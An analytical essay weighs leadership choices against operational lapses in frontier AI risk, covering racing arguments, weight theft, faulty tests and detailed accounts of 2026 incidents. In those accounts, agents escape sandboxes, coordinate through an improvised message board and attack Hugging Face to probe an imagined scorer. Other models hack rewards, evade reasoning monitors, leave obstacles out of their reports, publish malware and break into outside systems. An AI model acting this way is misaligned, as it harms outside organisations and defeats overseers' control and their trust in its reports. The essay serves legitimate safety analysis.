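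Leaders defend themselves differently, arguing that refusing to build would achieve little because others would carry on. In September Amodei wrote that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he called a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable.

The racing formulas partly support him. If the teams are hostile and nobody knows any team's capabilities, one team dropping out lowers the risk from 50% to zero when there are two teams, but only from 80% to 75% when there are five. A single refusal matters much less when many teams are racing. But if all five teams kept to total safety, the risk would be zero and each would have the same chance of winning as before. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

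The claim about rivals is also a better argument against stopping than against slowing down. Amodei now wants democratic countries, and eventually the United States and China, to coordinate on the pace of AI. Mowshowitz notes with approval that Amodei believes there are other ways to restrain China and that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. A leader who accepts this can't use foreign competition to excuse every hurried release.

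Amodei also argues that a careful company can make its rivals more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens and usually does good. But he thinks Anthropic's race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) also encourages the others to race there, and he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that the approach works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for being at the front.

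### When careful work may not be enough

Leadership choices matter more if nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, because building it would then be dangerous even if staff made no mistakes. Amodei is more optimistic. In November he argued that the risk depends on what safeguards developers put in place and how they test them, how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He accepts that the risks will never be zero but believes that the right choices can make them "very small".

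Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, the belief that good execution and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He thinks Amodei has to hold it, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. He grants that developers can make the risks much worse by making mistakes, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems apart from their economic and social effects.

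The label makes Amodei sound like a defender of the operational view, but he stresses the word "choices". His list includes both leadership choices, such as holding a model back, and execution, such as testing a safeguard properly. The two men mainly disagree about whether good decisions and good work would be enough for systems far more capable than today's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest people to warn about advanced AI, was much more pessimistic. In 2021 he said the main difficulty was technical. Even if a handful of developers cooperated well, he argued, somebody else would build a deadly system three months to two years later. To prevent that, the careful developers would need an AI powerful enough to stop everyone else, and they wouldn't have enough time to align it. He expected an extended period in which anyone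 with a copy could make the AI stronger by adding computing power, though nobody could safely add much, and he thought a fourth group would go ahead even if three held back.

Someone suggested to Yudkowsky that the problem was a failure of coordination, since humanity could agree not to build the system. He answered that the problem was technical at any level of cooperation he found remotely plausible.

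If Yudkowsky is right, developers could follow every procedure and still cause a catastrophe. Most of the risk would come from the decision to build, and preventing lapses would remove little of it. But better leadership at one company wouldn't help much either, since a cautious chief executive would give the world two more years at most. Only restraint by nearly every developer would help much, and Yudkowsky did not expect that.

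Amodei argues that developers can use extra time to learn. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He describes current models as an almost endless source of insight into how alignment succeeds and fails, and believes that one or two more years of work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Yudkowsky was speaking before these models existed. Current models' mistakes give researchers something to study, but nobody knows yet whether a fix that works on these models will also work on a system that is better at hiding its mistakes.

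Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, is among those who consider safety "an engineering problem". In *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026), an AFP report published by ETV Bharat, he adds that everyone needs to hope so, because otherwise it isn't solvable. His remark includes no evidence that good engineering would be enough.

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was in a test, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it could pass one that staff ran exactly as planned. A test that doesn't measure what it should is normally an operational lapse, but OpenAI has published these findings, so its leaders know that good results may be misleading. If they rely on such results without allowing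 for this, they are choosing to accept the risk.

### How much freedom leaders have

How much better leadership could help depends on whether competition leaves leaders any real options.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge in February 2026. Anthropic made and withdrew the pledge voluntarily, so both were leadership choices. The episode also fits the racing argument, because a promise to stop alone is harder to keep when rivals carry on. In November Amodei still wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This commitment is much weaker than the old one, because leaders can believe that safe AI is possible while lacking the safeguards for the model they are training.

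OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of discretion, because the company had the model ready, planned to release it in October, and was not forced to stop by any law or accident. It announced the decision on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes tests in which the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. The model was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the unauthorised behaviour.

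OpenAI gave up less than it might seem by holding the model back. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that the company planned to put the model's base through more reinforcement learning and use it for later GPT-6 models. The decision concerned public release, which is only one of the points at which a model can do harm. OpenAI had gone further the week before, when it paused training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

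OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. By then Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Gemini 4 Carbon, which launched at a lower price, had overtaken it on Artificial Analysis's overall index. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasised performance and cost, with input and output prices 20% below GPT-6 Astra's. This is the kind of pressure that the racing argument describes, though none of it proves that competition determined the release date.

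OpenAI may have had good grounds for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. In its tests, GPT-6.1 deceived users more often than the version before it, whereas GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, strengthened containment during training and testing, and tightened access to the less restricted versions. Even so, GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, and poor reporting was one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 was also the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, a measure of how far a model could help to develop better AI. OpenAI disclosed both facts and went ahead with the release, so if an omitted obstacle later hides a serious fault, OpenAI will have known of that risk when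 it released the model.

Company leaders may face a harder decision ahead. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) relayed a report by the news site Axios that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies or stop training more advanced ones. Staff told Axios that some unreleased models had become more capable and harder to control. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until reliable ways to control them exist. OpenAI said its new safety requirements might delay releases, and Anthropic had already postponed a stage of pretraining. Anthropic also warned that keeping a model in-house doesn't remove the risk. As of 24 November, neither company had announced a general halt, which would cost far more than delaying one model while an earlier one was still on sale.

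## Why might leaks, insecure systems and faulty tests account for most of it?

Leaders who decide to hold back a dangerous model could still lose it to a thief, or release it after all because a faulty test missed the danger. People who attribute most of the risk to operational lapses think failures like these are more likely to cause a catastrophe than a reckless decision.

### Stolen weights

Running a stolen frontier model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that someone who already had a model's weights could generate about 750 words for less than half a cent. A thief can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and nobody can take the copy back. A theft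 would therefore defeat a decision to offer a model only to vetted customers.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited reports of leaks at Meta in 2023 and at the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither led to a catastrophe, but those models were far less capable than today's.

RAND defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers that a developer could probably stop.

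| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff computers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
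| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no connection to the outside world; eight independent layers |

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the first two security levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require government help.

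Public estimates of developers' security levels are rough. In *Security* in May 2025, Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that aims to make SL5 possible, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, though some were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) put frontier companies broadly at SL3. The latest assessment is a December 2026 *Financial Times* report that relied on two people familiar with the matter. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, it placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, but Reuters could not verify this. Outsiders can't easily check either, because Anthropic leaves some details out of its public safety roadmap to avoid helping attackers.

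If these estimates are right, security has improved by at most about one level in 18 months. AI's hacking ability has improved much faster. Someone had used an OpenAI model to find one unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system, which Thiergart called a new milestone in her talk. A year later, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reported that Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of such flaws across almost every major operating system and browser.

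Anthropic had several lapses in the spring of 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that a misconfigured website system revealed information about Mythos Preview before the company planned to announce it, and that Anthropic then exposed the source code of its Claude Code application by mistake. In April, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Using a model through someone else's account is much less serious than stealing its weights, but these were ordinary mistakes at a company that takes security seriously.

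Good security still depends on leaders. At SL4, RAND expects a developer to put leak prevention ahead of its other goals and to let the security team refuse compromises, which no engineer can arrange alone. Security also takes money. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), a talk by a former Anthropic employee, describes how the company's security team grew from two part-time staff to a few dozen people. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, which covers the *Financial Times* report, notes that tighter controls might slow the development of new models. It also says Anthropic accepts that it needs to invest more in defending against advanced state attackers. The roadmap goals in Anthropic's scaling policy, including those on security, are public goals rather than hard commitments.

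By the rule set out earlier, a theft would belong to the joint paths if leaders knew that a capable state could steal the model and trained it anyway. But a generous budget wouldn't remove the lapses. RAND warns that even if security is otherwise comprehensive, a thief can succeed by finding one extra copy of the weights in a less secure place. (A theft also matters less if rivals would soon have built an equally capable model anyway.)

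### Errors that reverse the intention

Unlike theft, the sign error at OpenAI in 2019 involved no attacker. A small mistake in the code left a model writing explicit text overnight. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) explains how it happened. OpenAI was training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Paid workers judged possible continuations, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their judgements. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 to write continuations that the reward model scored highly.

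A language model can earn high scores with nonsense. Without any restraint, GPT-2 produced strings of cheerful words such as "easily easily easily!" The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from ordinary language. The model tried to maximise

*r* − *βD*,

where *r* is the reward model's score, *D* measures how far the model has moved from its original way of writing, and *β* sets how much that movement costs.

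Flipping the sign of *r* alone would usually have produced incoherent text. But the same mistake also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural English while it was trained towards the worst possible ratings. Because the workers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

The researchers noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. It would have let the people rating the text stop the training.

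Later research suggests that reward models may still be vulnerable to bad data. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe reversed preferences as ubiquitous in human feedback. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained an advanced reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers labelled to favour the harmful one. All the pairs came from one subject area, but the model's preferences also reversed in seven others. Because the researchers deliberately chose harmful pairs, the experiment is closer to a consistent error, such as a file with the "better" and "worse" labels swapped, than to ordinary rating mistakes, which are more scattered and may partly cancel out.

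These cases show that a small error can have a large effect on a model, but not that it would cause a catastrophe. GPT-2 was too weak to do much harm, and anyone who read its output could see that something had gone wrong. A complete reversal in a frontier model would probably be just as obvious, but a partial one that affected behaviour only in rare situations would be harder to find and could survive until release. An error during training could also become more dangerous if the model could act on other computers before anyone looked at it. Leaders would have decided to train a model that capable, and perhaps to leave it unattended, but they would not have chosen its goals.

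### When a careful leader trusts a bad test

Developers increasingly tie decisions about their models to test results. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for the tests and protections they planned to use as models improved, more than twice as many as a year earlier. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that nine developers' policies set capability thresholds. A developer needs tests to know whether a model has reached a threshold, so a faulty test can leave the right protections unused.

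Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, that a leader releases only models that pass a test, and that safe models always pass. If the test catches 90% of dangerous models, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If a fault makes the test catch only half of them, the chance rises to about 5%, and if it catches none, the chance is 10%. The leader is equally careful in all three cases. A faulty test could be worse than no test, because a leader who knew that nobody had checked the model might have held it back.

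The 2019 research includes a clear example of a test that measured the wrong thing. Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Human raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for the articles and 96% of the time for the posts. These ratings overstated the model's writing ability, because it was copying whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for the articles and 71% for the posts.

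Summaries that just repeated the first three sentences of the text also beat the human ones, 89% of the time for articles and 97% for posts, which exposed the problem with the ratings. The raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but no instructions to penalise copying. The researchers suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying because this let them work quickly. They missed the problem during training and found it by measuring how much text the model copied.

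Nobody's safety depended on those summaries. But a test for dangerous abilities could go wrong in a similar way if it rewarded something easy to check instead of the ability that mattered. The failures of 2026, in which test environments had connections that staff didn't know about, show that frontier developers still make basic mistakes in testing.

Leadership choices still matter, because leaders decide how much time and money testing gets and whether to act on the results. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group. It also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. At xAI, it found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, so even a perfect test might not change what the company does. If leaders ignore accurate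 results, the failure is one of leadership. But where leaders do follow the results, making them more cautious helps little if a faulty test shows no danger.

### Normal accidents

A good enough team might fix each of the weak points described so far, but the sociologist Charles Perrow thought some systems would have serious accidents even if people kept fixing their weak points. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he described two features that make this likely. One is interactive complexity, where parts of the system affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, where one step follows another quickly and with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone understands it.

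When a system has both features, several small failures can combine into a large one. Three Mile Island was Perrow's main example. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control room indicator led the operators to think it had closed. They reduced the flow of emergency water because they believed the reactor had too much water. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system works, even though they may be rare.

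Charles Perrow doubted that better management could prevent accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires strict procedures and central control, and he thought an organisation could not do both at once. Extra safety devices can also make a system more complex.

OpenAI's 2019 training system fits Perrow's description on a small scale. It collected ratings, trained the reward model and trained GPT-2 all at the same time. Ziegler and colleagues found that a bug in any of these tasks would break the whole process, and that they could hardly change one part without affecting the others. They often discovered problems with the ratings only after training had ended. The sign error did so much harm because it combined with the language penalty, the instructions about explicit text and the fact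 that nobody was watching. The researchers proposed finishing each stage before starting the next, which in Perrow's terms means looser coupling.

Other researchers were more hopeful. From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. Their examples included aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organisations train constantly, have people check each other's work, and let whoever knows most about a problem take charge of it. Even a junior sailor can stop operations on a carrier's flight deck if something looks unsafe, much as any Toyota worker can pull the cord.

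This research supports part of the operational view, since it suggests that the quality of execution can make a great difference. It is less reassuring about AI, because carrier crews launch and land aircraft thousands of times and learn from each small mistake, while AI developers release a substantially different system every few months. Good execution also requires leaders to value safety over output, which is again a choice.

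Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons. He found a series of dangerous incidents, although no weapon had ever gone off by accident, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better than high reliability theory did. A defender of high reliability theory could answer that the safeguards held every time, but it is hard to tell from a short record how much of this was luck.

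Perrow's conclusion makes it harder to use his work to defend the operational view. He argued that people should keep and improve some risky systems and restrict others, but abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power because accidents were unavoidable and the possible harm was too great. If frontier AI belongs in the last group, its accidents would begin as small lapses, but the effective remedy would be a decision not to build it.

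### What careful execution would require

Yudkowsky tried to describe an adequate AI developer in detail in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), which he wrote in November 2017 but which was not published until May 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He described several grades of performance for each dimension. The table gives the grade he called adequate, and the last column applies the distinction between those who run a project (command) and those who carry out its work (execution).

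| Dimension | What counts as adequate | Command or execution |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is | Command |
| Research closure | Everyone agrees to keep important ideas secret, and staff see only what they need | Both |
| Strong operational security | Major governments can't steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort | Execution |
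| Common good commitment | Leaders and staff put avoiding harm to humanity before other goals | Mostly command |
| Alignment mindset | The technical leader can foresee new kinds of failure and has the authority to prevent them | Both |
| Resources | The project can stay two years ahead of everyone else | Mostly command |

Only one of the six dimensions in Yudkowsky's "Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects" is purely about execution, but he still treated leaks as potentially fatal. He expected that, for at least a year, a developer would have an AGI it couldn't yet use safely enough to protect the world from other projects. During that time, anyone with a copy could remove the safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world. The argument depends heavily on his belief that such a system would be that dangerous and that hard to align.

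He also thought that a merged project would be only as secure as its weaker partner. This counts against Armstrong and colleagues' suggestion of merging projects to end a race, unless every partner is already secure. Secrecy is hard to maintain even without a merger. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that staff can reveal some valuable know-how in a brief conversation, and a reader of Yudkowsky's post noted that researchers can quit and take what they have learned to a competitor.

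Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger wrote in 2022 that no existing project was anywhere near adequate on all six dimensions. Yudkowsky's security standard is roughly RAND's SL4, so OpenAI and Anthropic would still fall short of it if the December 2026 estimate is right.

Yudkowsky thought the alignment mindset was the hardest to obtain. He doubted that a brilliant programmer with ordinary caution could succeed by following anyone's written instructions, because some of the ideas would turn out to be wrong and somebody would have to notice before the disaster.

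Steven Byrnes, who had debated the word "accident" with Krueger, reached a similar conclusion from engineering. He spent five years as a physicist at a firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor that had to work inside the sun's outer atmosphere. Such engineers know exactly what their device should do in every situation that matters. They understand why it should work, and they check that understanding against many tests to find what they have missed.

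Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to specify in advance what an AGI should do and guarantee that it will do it. A bridge designer can specify how far a bridge may sway in a given wind, but nobody could have given Jeff Bezos a full specification for building Amazon in 1994, because much of the business, including modern cloud computing, didn't exist yet. An AGI that could found and run such a company would be valuable because it could do things nobody had specified. A list of prohibitions doesn't solve the problem, since engineers don't know how to guarantee that an AGI will obey even a simple rule such as not breaking the law.

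Testing is also limited because staff can test an AGI in a safe environment, but they can't rehearse its first real opportunity to seize power, when it has to behave well. Byrnes compares this to testing a car on a warm, dry track and then driving it fast in freezing rain. One reader replied that engineers could still make AI highly reliable at narrower tasks, such as resisting certain kinds of hacking, and that this might be a big part of the solution. Byrnes thought this was better than nothing but inadequate, because a system can be very reliable in familiar conditions and fail in new ones.

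Byrnes still considers high-reliability engineering the minimum for a technology that has to work the first time, and thinks researchers need to find a version that applies to an AI's motives rather than to each of its actions. He was responding to Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who had criticised people worried about existential risk for neglecting this kind of engineering. Byrnes directed the criticism back at OpenAI and every other group racing to build AGI. He thinks they lack the ability, culture and time to do such engineering, and that most of them don't even want to.

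## What do the incidents of 2026 show about where failures began?

During tests in 2026, AI models made by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real organisations. Nobody at either company intended this, and the damage was limited. Both companies later published detailed accounts of the failures, and OpenAI's covers what its staff knew at several stages. Whether a failure was a choice or a lapse depends on what people knew, so we can judge the two views better with these accounts than by argument alone.

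The table covers the best-documented cases. Its second column lists deliberate decisions that made an incident possible, though company leaders did not necessarily make each one.

| Incident | Prior choice | Lapse | What the models did | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face (July) | Testing without the usual safeguards; restarting tests after agents had taken over an internal service | Unknown flaws in that service; weak follow-up of warnings; tasks with no solution | About 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 joined the attack | Loss of credentials, some private data and four private code repositories |
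| OpenAI agents inside OpenAI (July) | Testing without the usual safeguards | Keys from earlier break-ins that agents could still read | Took administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems | Possible exposure of some internal systems to the internet; no effect on customers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Testing without the usual safeguards | An open internet connection | Published malicious software in a public repository | 15 outside systems installed it; the model entered a security company's live database |
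| Claude Opus 4.7 | Testing without the usual safeguards | An open connection; a fictional target with a real company's name | Attacked a company that it recognised as real, in four runs | Bulk download of user data; deletion of records |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Testing without the usual safeguards | An open connection | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped on realising that they were real | Unauthorised access to other people's accounts |
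| Early Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Testing without the usual safeguards | An open connection; no working way to quit | Tried to quit eight times, then attacked an outside machine | Administrator access; changes to settings; exposure of one person's data |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 (reported in August) | Allowing internet access, without the usual safeguards | None in the connection | Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | Unauthorised activity on the live internet |

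Every case involved a decision to test a model without its usual safeguards, and a model that went beyond what it was supposed to do. Where a row contains a choice, a lapse and a misbehaving model, changing any one of them might have prevented the harm, so the table can't show which mattered most. Following the OpenAI and Anthropic cases in more detail helps show who knew what.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

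The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own with software tools. In each task, the agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI kept the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, but the agents could install software through an internal service that the sandboxes shared.

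In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to May. An agent in training had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach, so it tried to access the internet through the shared service and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and some cases of forbidden internet access.

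On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders found that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy activity continued until it knocked the service out on 4 July. Responders found evidence that agents had taken control of the service only after the outage. OpenAI shut the service down, blocked the flaw, built a new copy and let the tests resume on 7 July.

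Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, through a different flaw that OpenAI hadn't known about. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the next few days from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used a new message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and some took charge and gave the others work. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

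Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 units of Hugging Face's live data-processing system and spread from there. OpenAI did not notice the attack as it happened. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, though Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents only on 20 July, while investigating an alarm about agents in its research systems.

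### Who knew what before the attack

Much of this supports the operational view. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents and failed. Communication within the company was also poor. Its responders identified the message board on 27 June, but when the tests resumed, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, which suggests that better execution could have stopped the attack without a change in strategy.

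The advice on 27 June is harder to classify. The on-call staff knew roughly what the agents were doing and let the run go on, so this was a decision rather than an oversight. But on-call staff aren't OpenAI's leaders, so their decision, like the Uber engineers' decision to switch off the emergency brake, was a leadership choice only if leaders knew about it and let it stand.

The restart on 7 July gives the leadership view more support. By then OpenAI knew that agents taking this test had seized control of an internal service. It had blocked the route they used and restricted the requests they could make to the new copy, but it again ran capable models with reduced safeguards next to a service that they all shared. If the person who approved this was a leader who had heard about the takeover, that leader accepted a known kind of risk in a known part of the work, under the standard set out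 earlier. The restart looks more like a lapse if the approval came from a manager who believed the repair was enough.

Leaders were also responsible for the kind of model they were testing. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist with difficult work and to cooperate with other agents. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public with safeguards that the test left out. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so a cautious release policy would not have affected most of these agents. The decisions that mattered were about training and internal use.

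### Impossible tasks and an imaginary scorer

The agents had an incentive to cheat because many of their tasks had no proper solution. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators estimated that nobody could exploit 30 to 40% of the targets in the intended way.

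According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents soon found a way to work out the flags without doing the tasks. But they thought an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated, so they did not submit the flags. Hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool this scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

OpenAI had not set up any such check. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, the agents could have earned perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had. The test contained problems without solutions and would have given full marks for cheating. The agents might never have gone near Hugging Face if they had known those flags would be accepted. If they had been less capable and simply submitted the flags, OpenAI might have mismeasured their ability.

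A faulty test doesn't explain why the agents were willing to attack another company. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the results to help the group and were inclined to help their peers.

OpenAI found that training had reinforced some of this behaviour. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the setup, copied the original and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed the training runs that contributed to the research model and found that cheating had become more common. In one of these runs, agents also probed their surroundings more often as training went on, particularly when the tools they expected were missing or broken.

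The misalignment came partly from operational lapses during training. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure, small misconfigurations and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every task has a proper solution. But the company has studied reward hacking for about a decade and acknowledges that it still misses some cases. Its leaders knew about the general problem, though reviews uncovered many of the specific cases only after the attack. On the evidence so far, the broken tasks were operational lapses, but OpenAI chose to train at that scale despite knowing that doing so tended to produce them.

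On 20 September, an agent escaped from a restricted training run at OpenAI, which then paused some of its work. OpenAI's leaders had known about such escapes for two months. Whatever fault let this agent out, the decision to keep training capable agents was therefore closer to a leadership choice than anything that happened in July.

### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search for similar incidents in about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's reasoning and actions) from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search found three, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 9 September 2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, along with a fourth incident that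 had gone unnoticed since January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This makes it less likely that the company overlooked a worse case, though the first search shows that a company can look for its own failures in good faith and still miss one.

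The four incidents took place in seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of those runs. In each run, a single model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. One testing partner built all the exercises. Each time, the instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access and did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes the January incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally disabled its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to quit eight times and couldn't. It then found a machine belonging to an outside organisation, mistook it for part of the exercise and broke in. A working way to quit might have prevented this even with the internet connection open, so this case fits the operational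 view better than the other incidents do.

The case of Claude Mythos 5 fits it worst. The model got onto the internet early in its run and decided to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It spent hundreds of steps trying to get an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the software within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

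In July, Anthropic took Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation largely at face value and called the incidents closer to operational failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributed them to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The September assessment identified these problems as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

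### The evidence for biased reasoning

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that it was on the real internet. It showed each tool output from the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the run. The fresh copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so in only three cases, about 1%. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the rest. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but something about its situation during the incident led it to interpret the same evidence differently.

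In another experiment, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real and reran the model from a point just before it committed to publishing the software. The model said that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11% without the added signs. But it still took actions outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, much as it had before. If it had simply been mistaken about whether the internet was real, the stronger evidence should have changed what it did.

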